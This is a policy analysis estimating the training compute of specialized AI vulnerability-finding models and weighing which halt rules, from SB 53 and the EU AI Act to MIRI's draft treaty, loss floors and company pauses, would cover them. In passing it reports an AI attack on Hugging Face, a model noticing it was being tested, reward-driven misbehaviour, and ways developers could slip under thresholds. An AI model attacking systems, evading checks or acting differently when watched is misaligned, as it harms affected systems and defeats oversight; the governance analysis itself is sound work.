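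For some base models, an estimate from the formula that assumes 10 trillion tokens could be more than ten times too low. The estimate for gpt-oss-120b, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, corresponds to about 160 trillion tokens at 5.1 billion active parameters, which is an implausibly large amount of text for pretraining alone. OpenAI may have used a lot of computing for reinforcement learning, or the estimate may be based on the chips' running time, which would include work the formula leaves out. The institute's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fits the formula better. That model has about 37 billion active parameters, so its estimate corresponds to about 18 trillion tokens.

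In distillation, the stronger model also has to generate the training data. VulnLLM-R's two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, each analyzed every code sample eight times, producing about 207,000 answers. Generating text takes only 2 FLOP per parameter per token, but the teachers are much larger than the student. If every answer had run to 32,000 tokens, the teachers would have used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 13 times the upper estimate for the fine-tuning. At an average of 5,000 tokens, they would have used about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

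The teacher models' computing matters less for Antares. Most of its fine-tuning examples came from gpt-oss-120b, which needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to generate a token. Training the 3-billion-parameter Antares model on that token takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. If Cisco used every token the teacher generated, including the teacher's computing would raise the fine-tuning total by a little over half. Any discarded answers would raise it further.

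The table shows how the totals change. The base-model figures for VulnLLM-R and apex-flash-1 assume 10 trillion tokens of pretraining.

| Model | Security training alone | With the teachers' answers | With the base model too |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnLLM-R | up to 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | up to 5 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²³ |
| apex-flash-1 | 2 × 10²¹ | no teacher in this estimate | 10²⁴ |
| dfs-mini1 | 6 × 10²⁰ | no teacher in this estimate | 5 × 10²⁴ |

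A regulator could also count the computing used to train the teacher models. VulnLLM-R's total would then include 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP from DeepSeek-R1 alone, about ten times the amount from its base model.

### Security versions of a leading laboratory's models

A large laboratory can build a security model without using a frontier amount of computing. Microsoft made MAI-Cyber-1-Flash by fine-tuning its own coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash. The security model has 5 billion active parameters, so training it on the 15 billion tokens of the Cantina example would take only 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The Gemini model that Popa and Flynn announced also belongs to a cheaper line, Google's Flash models, though its size is unknown.

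The estimate changes for a security version of a laboratory's strongest model. According to OpenAI's *expanding daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the company trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to do better at certain tasks in exploit development and advanced security research. In one test of the model's ability to find unknown flaws, OpenAI gives it the current release of an open-source project and asks for the most damaging exploit it can produce, with a written explanation. If the training tasks resemble that test, a single attempt could use far more than 100,000 tokens.

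OpenAI does not publish parameter or token counts, so any figure here is an illustration. Suppose a frontier model has 200 billion active parameters, and its developer trains it on 10,000 security tasks with 1,000 attempts each and 100,000 tokens per attempt. The training would involve 10¹² tokens and take 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than 700 times the Cantina estimate. Sixteen H100s would need about eight years, and a laboratory with 100,000 of them could finish in about 11 hours.

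If the general model had taken 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the security training would add only about 3% to the total. Whether the project counts as small or frontier-scale then depends on whether the general model's training is included. The laboratory may also do some security training before it finishes the general model, which would make the two hard to separate even for the laboratory.

### How far the estimates could move

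For reinforcement learning, the largest unknown is the number of tokens. If Cantina's model made 100 attempts at each task and kept each one within Cisco's limit of 16,384 tokens, the total would be 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With 10,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens, it would be 2 × 10²² FLOP, about 600 times as much. Training runs near the upper end may become more common. depthfirst found that dfs-mini1 learned to take more turns per attempt during training, and the company expects more computing for training, more varied tasks and larger base models to improve the model's results.

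An agent that works in many turns normally stores its processing of earlier text and reuses it. Otherwise it would have to process the whole transcript again at every turn, which would raise the computation for an attempt with 50 equal turns from 8 FLOP per parameter per token to about 57.

Freezing most of the original parameters reduces the computing needed. A developer who trains only a small added set doesn't have to calculate how to change the frozen ones, which brings the factor of 6 down toward 4. Cantina froze most of its model, so it may have used up to a quarter less computing than the estimate.

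For fine-tuning, the number and length of the examples matter as much as the model's size. Dahiya and colleagues report tens of thousands of training examples for SuperIntel's models in one place and hundreds of thousands in another, though the two figures may describe different stages of preparing the data. The base model is a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, so the computing required also depends on how many are active. If each example has 4,000 tokens and training makes five passes over all of them, 30,000 examples and 4 billion active parameters take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With 300,000 examples and all 80 billion parameters counted, training takes about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 200 times as much. Both estimates are slightly high because the last two passes used only the best examples.

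The estimated computing needed to pretrain a model from scratch grows in proportion to the amount of training text. A 3-billion-parameter model would take 2 × 10²² FLOP on 1 trillion tokens and 4 × 10²³ FLOP on 20 trillion.

Developers also train versions they never release. Nie and colleagues trained at least eight variants of VulnLLM-R to see which parts of their method mattered, including one with 32 billion parameters that took about 4.6 times as much computing per token. Together, all the experiments behind a model could easily take ten times as much computing as the final run.

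Counting the base model changes the estimate for VulnLLM-R more than any of these uncertainties does. For apex-flash-1, the number of tokens affects the estimate about as much as counting the base model does.

These figures also become outdated quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and believes the recent trend is faster. At the threefold rate, a firm that needs 2 × 10²³ FLOP to pretrain a small model today would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP for an equally capable one in two years. On 16 H100s, pretraining would then take about five weeks instead of 11 months.

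## Which halt rules would reach a specialized security model

Training a specialized security model probably takes from about 10¹⁹ FLOP, for a small fine-tune, to 10²⁴ or more, for a security version of a leading laboratory's best model. Drafters could base a halt on the amount of computing used in training, on how well a model predicts text, or on a list of companies that must stop. Legislators, nonprofits and AI companies have already produced rules or proposals of each kind, and drafters in a hurry would probably borrow from them.

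### Compute lines in California and the European Union

California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and sets a civil penalty for noncompliance. It does not ban any training, so treating it as a model for a halt is an inference, but its definitions show how a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP works. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many kinds of task.

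The statute adds the compute used in the original training run to the compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A laboratory that used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold, though neither stage would do so alone.

A security firm usually starts from someone else's model, and California's definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" may treat such a firm differently. Suppose a firm uses 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to fine-tune an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10²⁶. The firm's version is arguably a frontier model, because the total includes the original training. But the law's definition of a "frontier developer", which the California Department of Technology quotes, covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing to train the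 model, and the firm used one five-millionth of what the original training took. A halt on training frontier models, as California defines them, might therefore stop the firm, while a halt on frontier developers would not.

The law places extra duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but only if they are frontier developers. Cisco earns far more than that, but its three-billion-parameter Antares model does not make it a frontier developer.

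The generality requirement creates a different gap. A laboratory could use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model only on source code, known flaws and exploits. Its lawyers could argue that the data is not broad and the output is not general, so the model is not a foundation model and cannot be a frontier model, however much compute it used. A halt that copied this definition could miss the kind of model that prompted the halt.

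According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, among other changes. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover this summer's attack by OpenAI's AI on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the bill, called the gap a mistake.

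The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. As the compliance company Secure Privacy notes, the Act regulates every provider of a general-purpose model and adds a stricter tier for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model belongs in that tier once the total computing used to develop it passes the threshold. That total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data before release.

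Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the firm cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model in the stricter tier and a third of 10²³ for any other.

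Specialized security models fall far short of this test. Training VulnLLM-R's base model took roughly 4 × 10²³ FLOP. A third of that is about 1.3 × 10²³, nearly 4,000 times the estimate for the fine-tuning. Cantina's reinforcement learning for apex-flash-1 would need about 170 times as much compute to meet the test. The guidelines also exclude models that can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech or playing chess. A model that could only label code as safe or vulnerable might be excluded, but one that also chats, writes patches and explains them probably would not be.

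### Frontier models that fall below the line

These laws assume that developers get more capable models mainly by pretraining on a larger scale. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, described this assumption as already doubtful in January 2025. Kaplan gave a concrete reason for that doubt in December 2026, reporting that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that this figure includes reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training.

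A halt on runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would thus have left most of this year's Claude models legal to train. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's article, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, because better algorithms keep improving the models that a given amount of computing can produce. Such a developer would still need computing for experiments and for generating artificial training data, but a rule that counts only the largest single run would not include that computing.

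backslashN calls this bad news for international agreements that inspectors would enforce by watching large computing clusters. In reply, another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He also says that the damage depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods have cut the requirement threefold, a model of that level still takes about 10²⁶. His figures are guesses, but the distance from a small firm's resources is large enough to survive big errors in them. Sixteen H100s at 40% use would need about 500 years for 10²⁶ FLOP, and 10,000 of them would need more than nine months.

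Security firms can download base models instead of training their own, so Kaplan's disclosure affects them mostly indirectly. If laboratories can publish strong open-weight models whose training stays under the threshold, security firms could keep getting good base models during a halt.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the main objection. Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says the lower threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge. He said leading models took about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. But the Claude models that took less than 10²⁶ FLOP are within ten times of it, which weakens his case that the threshold is far below the frontier.

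His worry about smaller developers hardly applies to security firms. The proposed threshold is about 5,000 times the estimated compute for Cantina's own training. Even depthfirst's dfs-mini1 reaches only half the threshold when the compute used to train its base model is included.

### The lower lines in MIRI's draft treaty

The compute lines in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty are low enough to affect some specialized training. They work as follows:

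- The treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³.
- A developer must report a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international agency before it starts.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers can train without approval or oversight.

Most fine-tuning falls in the free band. VulnLLM-R's fine-tuning is almost 300 times below the reporting line. Cantina's reinforcement learning used an estimated 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the reporting line, though the high estimate of 2 × 10²² would put it in the reporting band. A model that a firm pretrained from scratch with 2 × 10²³ FLOP would also fall in that band. The hypothetical security version of a frontier model, with 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, would exceed the post-training limit by a factor of 16.

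The separate limit on post-training suggests that the drafters meant to count only the computing used in the post-training run, not the computing used to train the base model. Otherwise most runs on a large existing model would exceed the limit before they started. The article on training does not define what separates one run from the next. A firm could train for 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, stop, test the result and start again from the saved copy. After ten rounds it would have used 9 × 10²² FLOP, nine times the reporting line, without filing a report, unless the agency treated the ten rounds as one run.

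Under the reporting rules, a security firm would have to hand over its training code, estimate the total FLOP and give the agency's staff supervised access to all of its data. The draft requires access logs and protection against leaks, but the data may include customers' private code and unpatched flaws. If the agency does not answer within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. A firm that retrains every few weeks on the latest flaws could not keep to its schedule.

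The agency can also monitor the run, ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Hacking skill would be an unwelcome surprise in most training but is the purpose of security training, so an inspector who applied the phrase literally could stop almost any security model in the reporting band. The agency can also pause a whole class of runs. After a serious AI-assisted attack, it might pause all security training above 10²² FLOP, which is the clearest way that fear of hacking could affect the treaty's scope.

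A developer could seek an exception instead. The treaty's Executive Council can create one by a two-thirds vote. The draft's examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but other activities that the agency's head considers safe could also qualify. An exception could permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that the agency will approve runs in the reporting band.

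Computer security is not among the examples. MIRI's longer agreement calls for exceptions for safe, application-specific AI, but a flaw-finding model may not count as safe, since its findings help attackers too. The council would consist of governments that hack one another to spy, so a country may struggle to win a two-thirds majority for its "defensive" security model. The council might approve a narrower exception, such as one for models that run only on the agency's computers or that report flaws only to the software's maintainers.

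The agreement's research restrictions cover new methods, regardless of how much computing they use. MIRI presumably wants to restrict such research because a method that gives small models much more skill for the same FLOP is a way around the compute thresholds. A team that developed a recipe like VulnLLM-R's might therefore need permission, while a firm that reused a published recipe on new data would not.

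MIRI's thresholds would also have to fall over time. If the computing needed for a given level of ability drops threefold a year, a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP in four years could match a run of 10²² today. The treaty lets its technical staff adjust the thresholds, and if they kept pace with that trend, the reporting threshold would by then be within a factor of four of the upper estimate for VulnLLM-R's fine-tuning. Successful limits on research would slow the trend, so stricter limits could keep small fine-tunes below the reporting threshold for longer.

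### Limits on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that companies compare models by how well they predict text, and that this measure inform shared safety standards. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability p to the word-piece that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p over the text, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right word-piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss. Better models have lower losses, so a limit would be a loss that developers agree not to go below.

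For a halt prompted by hacking, the attraction is timing. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and therefore before a model has learned to carry out a long attack. But the measure also ignores everything that happens after that point. Kaplan's objection, with the numbers that 机器之心 gives, uses Anthropic's in-house version of an index that combines many capability tests:

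| Model | Pretraining loss, as OpenAI measures it | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A floor at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable of the two. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, yet their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's curve the same way and concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

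Security training added to an existing model falls in this blind spot. A limit on loss would also miss a small model trained from scratch, but because the model would predict text much less well than the frontier models for which the floor was set. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so a small model pretrained mostly on code would do better on that test than on ordinary text, though its loss would probably still be well above the floor.

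A limit on loss could even lead laboratories to do more security training. Kaplan expects that laboratories unable to improve pretraining would do more reinforcement learning on smaller, cheaper base models, a method security firms already use. He thinks the shift would also be dangerous because a flawed reward can teach a model bad behavior, which heavier training amplifies. His evidence is preliminary. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the misbehavior score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, but the largest was also the most likely to realize it was being tested.

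Developers could also make a model's perplexity look worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains a Z. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, such as training the model on a goal slightly different from predicting the next word-piece. Customers do not pay for low perplexity, so a company would lose little by hiding it.

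Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project support the limit anyway as a first step, because they think it would slow general progress even if companies eventually found ways around it. But they find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. The same may be true of hacking, and in that case a floor on loss would do little to stop models from gaining the hacking skill that caused the alarm.

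Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI research AI does. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise wants monitoring and AI's share of development work to get as much attention as performance. The extra measures would detect heavy reinforcement learning on a frontier model, but they would work less well for a specialized one, because a general capability score hardly changes when a model improves only at hacking.

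### Rules that bind particular companies

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is the closest real example of a halt over hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's internal policy had committed it to pausing model development at that threshold, and this was the company's first such pause over safety.

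What it stopped was narrower than "model development". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these restrictions:

- OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models that it meant to release.
- It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, but went on with smaller training runs and tests.
- It applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra, to its security models and to all other work related to hacking.
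- A significant number of projects stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, with safety research first in line.

The pause applied to reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss does not cover. The third restriction also depended on a project's purpose, so a small security fine-tune inside OpenAI had to meet the same standard as work on Astra, however little computing it used. OpenAI could write such a rule because, unlike a government inspector, it knows what each of its projects is for.

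The restriction set conditions on security training but did not end it, and by November OpenAI had released GPT-6 Cyber. The restriction had no effect outside OpenAI, so Cantina, SuperIntel and every firm with a downloaded model could carry on as before.

Amodei wants legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and a controlled pace for the frontier as a whole. The proposal targets companies at or near the frontier and AI that speeds up AI research. A firm that trains a small model to read C code fits neither description. A frontier laboratory that trained the same model might have to include the model in its risk assessment.

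The AI Futures Project offers several rules, which would have different effects on security training at frontier companies. Its pause would leave these companies no computing for any training. A milder rule would reserve 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for improving their models. A security version that added about 3% to the computing used for a general model might well fit within that 5%, but it would compete with everything else the company wanted to train.

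Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out how auditors could check what share of a company's computing goes to capabilities work. They define this work as any computing that makes models more capable, including training, experiments and generating training data. Security fine-tuning fits that definition, even when its purpose is defensive. In their example, pacing cuts a company's capabilities work from 66% to 20% of its computing. An appendix covers how to apply the scheme to frontier companies alone.

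Rules of this kind need to stop companies from moving the work elsewhere. The AI Futures Project worries that a frontier company could pay an outside firm to generate training data, so the project would ban such purchases, along with training on customers' data. A security firm could still train models for itself but could not sell AI-written examples of flaws to OpenAI. If a frontier company bought Cantina, the company's training limits would presumably apply to Cantina too.

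Under another of the group's options, only AI models that had finished training at least a set time earlier, such as nine months, could help with AI research and development. If the rule applied to everyone, a security engineer at a small firm could fine-tune a small model but could not ask the newest Claude to write the training code. If it applied only to frontier companies, the engineer could use newer models for this work than those companies' own staff could.

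The group's preferred long-term rule would cap the risk each company creates, as judged by outside assessors. The rule could take hacking ability into account directly, whatever the size of the training run. But the assessors would examine frontier companies for existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its control over its future. A small model that helps criminals break into hospitals could do serious harm without affecting their estimates.

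### Which tools each rule would reach

The table applies four kinds of rule to six tools. It uses the earlier estimates of training compute and counts only the developer's own training, which in the last row includes the general model's because the laboratory trained that too. The last column assumes that an independent security firm makes every tool except the laboratory's.

| Tool | Compute line at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty | Limit on pretraining loss | Pause for frontier companies |
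|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer | No: it involves no training | No: it involves no training | No: it has no loss to measure | No: it is not a model |
| Static analyzer | No: people write its rules | No: people write its rules | No: it has no loss to measure | No: it is not a model |
| Fine-tune of a 7-billion-parameter model (4 × 10¹⁹) | No: at least 250,000 times too small | No: 250 times below the reporting line | No: the pretraining is already over | No: the firm is not at the frontier |
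| Open model with added reinforcement learning (2 × 10²¹) | No: at least 5,000 times too small | Probably not: five times below the reporting line, but the estimate is rough | No: loss ignores this stage | No: the firm is not at the frontier |
| Small model from scratch (2 × 10²³) | No: at least 50 times too small | Partly: the firm must report it, and the agency can pause it | No: it predicts text too poorly | No: the firm is not at the frontier |
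| A laboratory's security version of a frontier model (1.6 × 10²⁴ on top of 5 × 10²⁵) | Yes at 10²⁵, no at 10²⁶: the total is about 5 × 10²⁵ | Yes: the post-training exceeds 10²³ | Only if the general model crosses the limit | Yes: the laboratory has to stop training |

If MIRI's treaty also counted the compute used to train the base model, the result would change for three models. VulnLLM-R, at 4 × 10²³ FLOP, would move into the reporting band. Apex-flash-1 would be right at the limit of 10²⁴, and dfs-mini1, at 5 × 10²⁴, would be illegal to train. But the same rule would apply to anyone who built on those base models. A hospital that adapted gpt-oss-120b to summarize patients' notes would break the treaty just as depthfirst would, though its own training would have used perhaps a millionth of the base model's compute.

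To catch a small fine-tune, a threshold counting only the compute used for fine-tuning would have to be around 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilization performs that much computation in about seven hours. A company would also reach the threshold by training a seven-billion-parameter model on 250 million tokens of its own documents, since 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2.5 × 10⁸) is about 10¹⁹. The rule would cover law firms, translators, university courses and hobbyists, and inspectors would have to look for runs that fit on a single chip.

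Drafters would have trouble separating security models from general ones with a capability test, because general models have much of the same skill. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 36 of Cantina's 60 tasks before any security training, and apex-flash-1, the security-trained version, solved 40. A threshold of 38 would separate the two, but the test is so small that a second run might reverse their order. Any threshold that reliably caught the specialized model would also catch the general one, along with every more capable model that companies use to write ordinary software.

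A ban on training for a forbidden purpose would not avoid that problem in practice. Developers train coding models on millions of past code fixes, many of which repair security flaws. If the ban covered all training that improves a model's ability to find vulnerabilities, it would stop most work on coding assistants, including work to make them write safer code. If it covered only training that a company described as security work, companies would avoid the ban by describing their training as something else.

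A halt would reach fuzzers and static analyzers only if it forbade people from running programs that search for flaws. That rule would outlaw compiler warnings about unsafe code, the checks many companies run before each release, and Google's OSS-Fuzz.

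## Whether specialized models keep improving once frontier training stops

Most of the rules described so far would let an independent security firm keep training. A halt could still slow the firm down, because the firm starts from a general model that someone else trained and often uses a stronger model to write its training examples. If no new general models appear, the firm has to find improvements elsewhere.

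### What the general model contributes

Much of a specialized model's skill is there before the security training starts, as the tests of apex-flash-1 and VulnLLM-R suggested. Nie and colleagues think their recipe worked better on the newer Qwen3-8B because it had seen more Python and C code during pretraining and could already reason step by step. They also tried a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the older generation, which raised F1 from 0.601 to 0.683 on C and C++, but only from 0.730 to 0.754 on Python and hardly at all on Java.

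Scaffolds also depend on the general model. Niels Provos, whose flaw-finding workflow APNIC described, writes that model quality "sets the floor for what orchestration can extract". His workflow ran well on the open-weight model GLM 5.1. It found an unreported 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library, where the code truncated a number when calculating how much memory to reserve. A small distilled version of Qwen 3.5 could not run the workflow at all.

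### How distillation passes on skill

A stronger model can also contribute as a teacher, by supplying worked reasoning for a smaller one to learn from. VulnLLM-R had two open-weight teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and the core of the process had three steps:

1. The teachers answer. Each analyzes a piece of code without being told whether it is vulnerable, and writes out its reasoning and then its verdict.
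2. A program discards every answer with a wrong verdict, along with its reasoning.
3. The student trains on the rest. It reads the code and then the teacher's text, one token at a time. At each point, training raises the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. The student therefore learns the steps of the analysis as well as the verdict.

The filter lets developers get good examples from an unreliable teacher. At first, only a small fraction of Nie and colleagues' samples had a correct answer from either model, so they asked each model eight times. If a teacher is right one time in ten and its attempts are independent, sixteen attempts have about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of producing at least one correct answer. If it is right one time in a hundred, the chance is only 15%. A stronger teacher therefore matters most for hard flaws, which a weak one almost never gets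 right.

Human expertise can fill part of that gap. The team wrote 73 rules, covering 19 types of flaw, as hints for the hardest cases. Under one rule, for programs that open files, the teacher had to check that the program works out a file's real location before deciding whether a user may read it.

The filter checks verdicts but not reasoning, so a lucky guess with a bad explanation gets through. It still seems to work better than the main alternative, rationalization, in which the teacher sees the right answer before explaining it. Li, Yu and Wang (2026) compared ways of training models to detect vulnerabilities and found that keeping only the correct answers did much better than rationalization. A likely reason is that a teacher given the answer can write a convincing explanation without having found the flaw. Huang and colleagues gave their teacher the right answer, which may be part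 of why their small models still struggled to tell vulnerable code from its repaired version.

A developer can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities instead of only its text. Wei and colleagues describe a loss of this kind:

loss = α × (error against the known answer) + (1 − α) × (difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each part counts. This method gives the student more information, because it learns which other tokens the teacher gave a high probability. But the developer needs the teacher's full probabilities, which anyone can calculate for an open-weight model but companies rarely reveal for a closed one.

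A student model can outperform its teachers. VulnLLM-R beat both of its teachers, probably because the filter removed their mistakes and because the two tended to make different ones. A student trained on both also did better than students trained on either alone. Security firms could therefore keep combining existing teachers during a halt. But VulnLLM-R also benefited from teachers newer than its base model, Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024. Both teachers appeared in early 2025. A halt would cut off the supply of better teachers and better base models.

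### How much specialization adds

Nobody has tested successive general models on Cantina's tasks, so the gain from Cantina's training is hard to compare directly with the gain from a new model generation. Percentage points are a poor way to compare gains on different tests, since moving from 60% to 67% is not the same achievement as moving from 5% to 12%. Odds, meaning successes divided by failures, are a fairer measure. Cantina's base model solved 36 of 60 tasks, which gives odds of 36/24, or 1.5. After training, it solved 40, which gives odds of 40/20, or 2, about 1.3 times as high.

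| Change | Test | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash to apex-flash-1 (security training) | Cantina's tasks | 60.0% | 66.7% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5-Cyber (security training) | ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber (new general model) | ExploitGym | 32.1% | 48.5% | 2.0 |
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 (new general model) | ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 3.7 |

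In these four cases, a new general model improved results at least as much as security training did. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in difficulty, Cantina's gain is small enough to be chance, and part of the gain for GPT-5.5-Cyber may come from fewer refusals.

Google's results are more favorable to specialization. Popa and Flynn tested Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Given the same number of attempts, it found 55 separate confirmed issues, compared with 47 for the general Gemini 3.5 Flash. On a test of hard-to-find critical flaws, it also beat Gemini 3.6 Flash, the next general model. Security training can therefore help more than a small upgrade to the general model. Google still moved to a newer base soon afterward. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs*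 (2026) reports that Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber in September, about two months after the 3.5 version.

The larger difference is that new general models keep arriving. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of tasks, each new general model doubles its odds of success, and security training multiplies those odds by 1.9 but works only once. After three new general models, the success rate is about 77% without security training. With the original model and one round of security training, it is about 45%. Whether security training really works only once therefore matters for a halt.

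### More tasks for reinforcement learning

The evidence against a quick limit comes mainly from GLM-5.3, the general model in the last row of the table. Its maker, Z.ai, started from the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's announcement: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3." The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can develop exploits for real vulnerabilities, more than doubled.

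Accounts differ on how much of the extra training was about security. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that it was not a dedicated security model, and that the skill appeared as Z.ai trained it on longer and more varied software work. A security firm could imitate the training on a smaller scale if the gain came from practice on security tasks, but it would need far more computing and a much wider range of tasks if the gain came from broad software training.

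Security provides plenty of tasks suited to this kind of training, and small firms are a long way from running out of them. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), the security researcher David Brumley explained that a program can check later steps of an attack, such as whether the model managed to read memory, as well as the first crash. Cantina used only 50 vulnerability cases, while Nie and colleagues collected 1,399 usable cases from ARVO, a public collection of reproducible flaws in open-source software. Google has a database of more than 700,000 known open-source vulnerabilities.

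However, a model cannot learn from every task. GRPO, the method Cantina used, learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and succeeds on each with probability p. The group then contains both successes and failures with probability:

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

A model that solves a task 30% of the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. The chance falls to 8% if the model solves the task one time in a hundred, and to less than 0.1% if it solves it one time in 10,000. With so few successes to learn from, a weak model would gain almost nothing from more of the hardest tasks. Developers can partly get around this with partial credit or easier versions of a task, and Cantina gave the model guidance in one of its three versions of each case. But a stronger general model succeeds more often on hard tasks, so it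 can learn from tasks that a weaker one cannot.

GLM-5.3 may already show such a limit. Z.ai acknowledges that the model is better at reviewing code and at finding and confirming vulnerabilities than at deeper exploitation or complete attacks. More training might fix that, but successes useful for training are rarest at the hardest stage.

### Better scaffolds

Scaffold improvements need no training, and some have been large. Dahiya and colleagues' best set-up found 83 flaws, while their simplest found 17.

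Scaffolds can also replace some use of frontier models. Microsoft's MDASH scaffold gives up to 90% of its tasks to a small security model and sends the hardest 10% to GPT-5.4. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* reports that this costs half as much as Microsoft's previous best combination of models. The system scored 96% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, when any crash counted as a success. Microsoft could keep using this arrangement during a halt on training. But a score of 96% leaves little room for improvement, so testers would need harder tests to tell whether scaffolds were still getting better.

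Better scaffolds do not make all models equal. The security company Hacktron tested eight models in its own scaffold on the same code and counted the real vulnerabilities each found. Hacktron's *Open-weight models vs frontier models* reports that open-weight models still trailed the best frontier models, though by a narrow and shrinking margin. Hacktron wanted to know whether it could depend less on closed models, so it had some reason to hope for a small gap.

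Provos's work suggests that gains from better workflows have a limit. The improved workflow found flaws without steering, but he used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge how serious GLM 5.1's discovery was because he considered Opus the stronger model for such deep analysis.

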